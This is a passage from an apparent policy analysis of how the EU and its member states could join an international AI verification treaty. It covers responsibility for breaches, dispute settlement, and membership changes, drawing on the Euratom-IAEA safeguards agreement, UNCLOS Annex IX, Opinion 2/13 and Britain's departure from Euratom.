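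The United States signed the AI convention, which admits the EU by name, so American negotiators could evidently accept the EU as a party in its own right. The convention left open whether the EU would have 27 votes, so signing it did not mean accepting that number. The United States did not sign the Cybercrime Convention when it opened for signature, but The Record reported only that the State Department was still reviewing the text, so the missing signature is not evidence either way about the US view of the clause on regional organizations.

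The larger obstacle in Washington has been the idea of a global treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States would have to change its mind about a treaty before the EU's place in it mattered. If it did, it would probably want few parties and quick decisions. It might welcome one European signature in place of 27, but it would be unlikely to give the EU 27 votes.

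## Who answers for a breach, and what happens when membership changes

If a company in one EU country breaks an AI treaty, the inspectors need to know whom to hold responsible. That is simple if only states have joined the treaty, but if the EU and its members have both joined, each may blame the other. If the EU has joined alone, the inspectors can turn only to the EU, even if the site belongs to a national government that has made no commitment to them.

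### How the 1973 safeguards agreement deals with a breach

The 1973 agreement between Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA has no general rule on responsibility. Article 18, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), lets the IAEA's Board of Governors demand immediate action from Euratom or a state, "in so far as either Party is individually concerned". The agreement doesn't define this phrase, but its division of tasks usually shows which party is concerned. If Euratom's monthly reports stopped, the Board would call on Euratom. If Germany refused visas to inspectors, it would call on Germany. Article 9 requires both Euratom and the state to ensure that inspectors can do their work, so if a German plant kept inspectors out, the Board could call on both.

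Article 19 covers more serious cases. The Board can act if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion of nuclear material. It does not have to find that anyone diverted material, or who did it. The Board must give Euratom or the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and can then report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA's Statute also allows the agency to suspend a member that does not comply. Euratom is not a member, so only a state can lose its rights in this way.

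An AI treaty could usefully copy Article 19. Inspectors who could not rule out a forbidden training run could then say so without first working out whether the EU or a national government was at fault.

Article 17 applies international law to claims for damage caused by inspections, except damage from nuclear accidents. Most other disputes can go to five arbitrators under Article 22. Euratom and the states jointly name two, the IAEA names two, and those four choose the chair. If one side has not named its arbitrators within 30 days, Euratom or the IAEA can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. At least three arbitrators must support a decision, which then binds the IAEA, Euratom and the states concerned. Findings under Article 19 are exempt from arbitration, so neither Euratom nor a state could use it to delay a report to the Security Council.

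This procedure treats Euratom and its members as one side. If Euratom blamed Germany for a failure and Germany blamed Euratom, they would still have to agree on the same two arbitrators. Countries outside the agreement can't start an arbitration, so a worried neighbour would have to raise its concerns through the IAEA.

### The general rules on responsibility

Where a treaty doesn't settle who is responsible, general international law applies. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the subject in June 2011. Under these articles, an organization is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations (Centre for International Law, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, 2011).

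Breaches are hard to attribute to the EU because national officials carry out most EU law. An organization answers for its own organs and agents, and for officials whom a state has placed at its disposal, but for those officials only if it has effective control over what they do. A Spanish official who inspects a data centre on the orders of a Spanish ministry doesn't clearly fit either description, so a mistake by that official would probably be attributed to Spain.

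The EU has argued for a different rule in trade disputes. In 2005 a World Trade Organization panel accepted the EU's explanation that national authorities act as organs of the Community when they carry out Community law. The 2011 articles allow special rules like this one. An AI treaty should state which rule it follows, because otherwise the EU and a member state could each plausibly argue that the other was responsible.

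The articles also limit the excuses an organization can use. Under Article 17, the EU would be responsible if it got around a treaty by ordering its member states to do what it had promised not to do, even if those states are not parties and so break no obligation of their own. Under Article 32, an organization can't rely on its internal rules to justify failing to end a breach or repair the harm. If the EU promised access to every large computing site without excluding military ones, it could not avoid these duties by saying it has no power over defence ministries.

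Member states are fairly well protected from liability for an organization's breach. Under Article 62, a state answers for an organization's wrongful act only if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, the presumption is that the injured party must pursue the organization first. Germany, for example, would not be liable for a breach by the EU merely because it is a member.

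Article 49 lets any party, even one that has suffered no damage, demand an end to a breach if the obligation protects a collective interest of the parties. This would be important for AI because a secret training run might endanger everyone without causing any country a measurable loss.

These articles are not a treaty, and courts have had few chances to test them. In its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), the International Law Commission acknowledged that several of them rest on limited practice. They are a reasonable guide to what a tribunal would do, but negotiators would take a risk by relying on them instead of addressing responsibility in the treaty itself.

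### The Law of the Sea Convention

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the EU joined alongside its member states, protects outsiders better. Its *Annex IX. Participation by International Organizations* requires an organization and its members to declare which powers the members have transferred. Members are presumed to have kept any power they have not declared as transferred. Whichever of them holds the relevant power is responsible for a breach.

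Article 6 of Annex IX also lets any state that is a party ask the organization or its members who is responsible for a specific matter. If they don't answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable, so the injured country can claim full compensation from any one of them. Declarations of competence don't give injured countries this protection by themselves, as Euratom's incomplete declaration under the nuclear safety convention showed. Joint liability also gives the organization and its members a strong reason to agree on who is responsible.

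An AI treaty would need a fixed deadline instead of "reasonable time". A delay of a few months is acceptable in a fishing dispute, but a company could finish a large training run in that time.

In 2015 the Law of the Sea Tribunal considered a question about liability from a fisheries commission of West African states. The commission had asked who was liable when foreign vessels operating under an agreement with an international organization fished illegally in its members' waters. The EU makes such agreements alone because it has exclusive competence over conserving fish stocks. Its member states register the vessels but are not parties to the agreements.

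According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015), the judges held unanimously that the duties of the state where a vessel is registered become the EU's duties under such an agreement. Only the EU can be liable for breaching the agreement. It is liable if it fails in its duty of "due diligence", which means taking the necessary measures to make vessels comply, so it is not automatically liable whenever a Spanish trawler breaks the law.

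The same reasoning would apply to a treaty that limits what AI companies do. If the EU were the only party and a French company secretly broke a training limit, the EU would be in breach if it had supervised the company poorly, but not necessarily if the company had deceived a competent regulator. Countries that wanted a stricter promise would have to write one into the treaty. The opinion is advisory, and it concerned a field where the EU's exclusive competence was not in doubt. It gives little guidance on a breach by a member state's army.

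### Why an outside tribunal can't divide the blame

Other countries might prefer a tribunal that could hear both the EU and the member state and decide which was responsible. The EU can't agree to this because the Court of Justice ruled it out in Opinion 2/13 of December 2014, on the EU's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under that convention. The draft agreement allowed the EU to join a case against a member state as a "co-respondent", or second defendant, if EU law might have caused the violation. If someone sued Austria over a measure that EU law required, for example, the EU could ask to join the case, and the court would decide whether the EU's reasons for joining were plausible. If the court found a violation, it would normally hold both Austria and the EU responsible, but it could hold only one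 of them responsible.

*The Court of Justice delivers its opinion on the draft agreement* (2014), a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains the objection to the first step. To judge whether the EU's reasons were plausible, the Strasbourg court would have to assess the EU's rules on the division of powers, and its decision would bind both the EU and its members. The opinion raised the same objection to letting Strasbourg choose one responsible party. The objection would have remained even if the EU and Austria had agreed on who was responsible and asked Strasbourg only to confirm it, because only the Court of Justice may check whether such an agreement follows EU law.

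The Court also objected that member states could have sued each other, or the EU, in Strasbourg over matters covered by EU law. Member states have promised in the founding treaties not to take such disputes elsewhere. Ireland broke this promise when it brought a case against Britain under the Law of the Sea Convention over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland should have used the EU's courts, because the provisions it relied on had become part of EU law.

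Negotiators rewrote the human rights agreement to meet these objections. Under the Council of Europe's *Final consolidated version of the draft accession instruments* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights must admit a co-respondent if the EU concludes in a reasoned assessment that the conditions are met. If there is a violation, the court must hold both respondents responsible. The EU and its members can't bring cases against each other, and members can't sue one another over EU law. The draft attributes the acts of national officials to their state even when the officials are applying EU law. The EU had argued for the opposite rule in the trade dispute.

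*Between lights and shadows*, an article on the new draft, argues that joint responsibility is fully consistent with Opinion 2/13 because the Strasbourg court never has to interpret the division of powers between the EU and its member states. Outsiders lose little, since although they have to accept the EU's assessment of whether it should be a party to the case, they can hold both defendants to the judgment once it joins.

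Under the EU's trade agreement with Canada, by contrast, a Canadian investor with a complaint first asks the EU whether to sue the EU or the member state, and the answer binds the tribunal. If the EU doesn't answer within 50 days, the investor sues the member state if only that state's measures are at issue, and otherwise the EU. As under Annex IX, the injured party can proceed even if the EU stays silent. The Court of Justice approved the arrangement in 2019.

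One of the Court's objections to the human rights agreement remains unresolved. In 2014 the Court refused to let Strasbourg review acts under the common foreign and security policy that the Court could not review itself. In 2023 the negotiators left this point for later. The Commission asked the Court for a new opinion in November 2025, and the Court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court should refuse again because the founding treaties have not changed. However, the Court's position has moved somewhat. In 2024 it accepted that it could hear claims about an EU mission in Kosovo as long as they did not concern political or strategic choices.

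This point would matter for an AI treaty that the EU joined under its foreign and security policy. The objection may be weaker in that case, because arbitrators deciding whether the EU kept to a computing limit would not be reviewing its acts for human rights violations. But the Court has not said so, and a government that opposed the treaty could ask the Court for an opinion before the EU joined.

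To be safe, the dispute clause of an AI treaty would have to avoid:

- asking a tribunal whether the EU or a member state had power over a site;
- letting a tribunal divide responsibility between them on that basis;
- allowing EU members to sue each other, or the EU, over matters that EU law covers;
- giving a tribunal the final word on what an EU law such as the AI Act means.

Copying Article 22 of the 1973 agreement would carry some risk, because arbitrators might have to decide whether Euratom or a state was "individually concerned". They could probably decide this from the tasks the agreement gives each, without interpreting EU law. An AI treaty could reduce the risk by listing the duties of the EU and its member states separately.

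### When a state joins or leaves Euratom

Article 23 of the 1973 agreement lets new Euratom members join without renegotiation. The agreement takes effect for a non-nuclear state once the state has told the IAEA that its procedures are complete and Euratom has confirmed that it is ready to apply safeguards there. Croatia, for example, joined the EU in July 2013, but the agreement did not apply to it until April 2017. Until then, Croatia's own agreement with the IAEA stayed in force, so the delay did not interrupt inspections.

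When a new member joins, Article 23 suspends safeguards under its older agreements with the IAEA for as long as the joint agreement is in force. It does not end those agreements, and any promise in them not to use the items they cover for military purposes still applies.

The agreement has no matching article on leaving Euratom. Article 25 keeps the agreement in force "as long as the States are Parties to the Treaty", meaning the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and does not mention membership of Euratom. A non-nuclear state that left Euratom would therefore seem to remain bound to accept safeguards. But Euratom would no longer have the power to collect its companies' records or inspect its plants. As a result, much of the agreement would stop working there until the state and the IAEA made new arrangements.

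### Britain's departure from Euratom

Britain, the only state to have left Euratom, had its own 1976 agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. According to *BREXATOM* (2019), Euratom had applied safeguards at all of Britain's civilian nuclear sites since 1973. By leaving, Britain lost both Euratom's inspectors and the 1976 agreement.

Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply until the end of that year under a transition arrangement. Britain had already signed a new safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in June 2018. In the text the UK government (2024) later published in its treaty series, Britain accepts safeguards directly, with no role for Euratom. Both agreements took effect when the transition ended on 31 December 2020, so there was no gap in safeguards.

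As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain could still choose whether to accept IAEA inspections, but it had a commercial reason to accept them because countries that sell nuclear fuel and equipment usually insist on safeguards. Euratom's supply agreements would no longer cover Britain either, so in 2018 it signed its own cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. It signed another with Euratom in December 2020.

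Britain had to replace Euratom's inspectorate. In an impact assessment, the UK government (2018) considered only one option, a national system equivalent to Euratom's in coverage and effectiveness. The government gave the task to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated nuclear safety. Regulations made in 2019 require operators to send the office a plan for accounting for and controlling their nuclear material, and to follow it.

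The change moved costs from the EU budget to Britain. Euratom had supplied the inspectors and kept the central accounts of nuclear material, so Britain had to recruit and train its own inspectors and build a national accounting system. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain also took over the safeguards equipment Euratom had installed at British sites and had to reimburse the EU for its value. In 2021, Britain introduced fees regulations so that nuclear operators would help pay for the new system.

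The new system seems to work. In its *Safeguards annual report 2025*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation says it enabled Britain to meet all its international safeguards obligations and delivered its reports to the IAEA on time, although the regulator is assessing its own work. According to the UK government, a review published in 2023 found that parts of the regulations worked well and others needed changes. The government then proposed changes that included removing rules left over from the transition.

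Britain had the advantage of an experienced nuclear regulator, a treaty partner that wanted the inspections to continue, and almost four years between giving notice and losing Euratom's inspectors. The EU's founding treaties give a departing state only two years, unless all the governments agree to extend the period or the two sides settle on an earlier date. A smaller country with no regulator of its own might not have been ready in time.

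### If the EU is the only party to an AI treaty

Suppose the EU has joined an AI verification treaty without its member states, and inspectors suspect that a data centre in Ireland has hosted a forbidden training run. They complain to the EU, and nobody has to ask whether Ireland is responsible, because Ireland is not a party. The EU would avoid the main problem in Opinion 2/13. The treaty could give a tribunal power to decide whether the EU had breached the treaty, as long as it did not also interpret EU law.

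The EU would then have to remedy the breach inside Ireland. If the company was at fault, the Commission could act against it under EU law. If the Irish government refused to cooperate, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice and ask for an urgent order, but governments sometimes ignore such orders. In May 2021 the Court told Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów while it considered a complaint by Czechia. Poland kept mining, even after the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day in September. The Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds, but the mine was still operating when the two countries settled in February 2022, nine months after the order, and an illegal training run would have finished long before then.

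Under the 2011 articles, other parties could respond by suspending obligations they owed to the EU, after asking it to comply and offering to negotiate. For example, if they had promised to supply AI chips under the treaty, they could withhold deliveries. This would affect companies in all 27 member states, including the 26 that had done nothing wrong. Those 26 governments would have good reason to put pressure on Ireland, but they might also regret letting the EU join alone.

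Each member state could also declare that it accepts responsibility for breaches by its own authorities. Article 62 of the 2011 articles recognizes such declarations, and a state could make one without becoming a party. On matters within the EU's exclusive competence, the EU would probably have to authorize the declaration first. The declaration would give other countries a government to hold to account, but it would lose some of the simplicity of having a single European party.

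A departure from the EU would cause more trouble than a breach. When Britain left Euratom, it remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state that left the EU would have no obligations under an AI treaty that only the EU had joined, because Article 216 binds states only while they are members. On the day it left, its data centres would fall outside the treaty's limits and EU inspectors would lose their powers there. The state would not have to use the treaty's withdrawal procedure.

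The treaty could require the EU to tell the other parties as soon as a member state gave notice that it was leaving. It could also let that state join the treaty with a simple notification that took effect when it left the EU. Neither measure would force a reluctant government to join. The other parties could add some pressure by agreeing in advance to stop chip exports to any country that left the EU without accepting the treaty. Britain's need for nuclear suppliers similarly helped to keep it under inspection.

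New EU members would be easier to deal with, because the treaty would bind them automatically. But a candidate such as Ukraine might already be a party to the AI treaty when it joined the EU. Article 23 suggests suspending its separate membership instead of ending it, so that its own obligations would revive if it left the EU. Existing member states could make the same arrangement by ratifying at the start, with the EU's permission, on terms that took effect only if they left. The treaty would then have a single European party for as long as the EU's membership stayed the same, and no country could escape the limits by leaving the EU.
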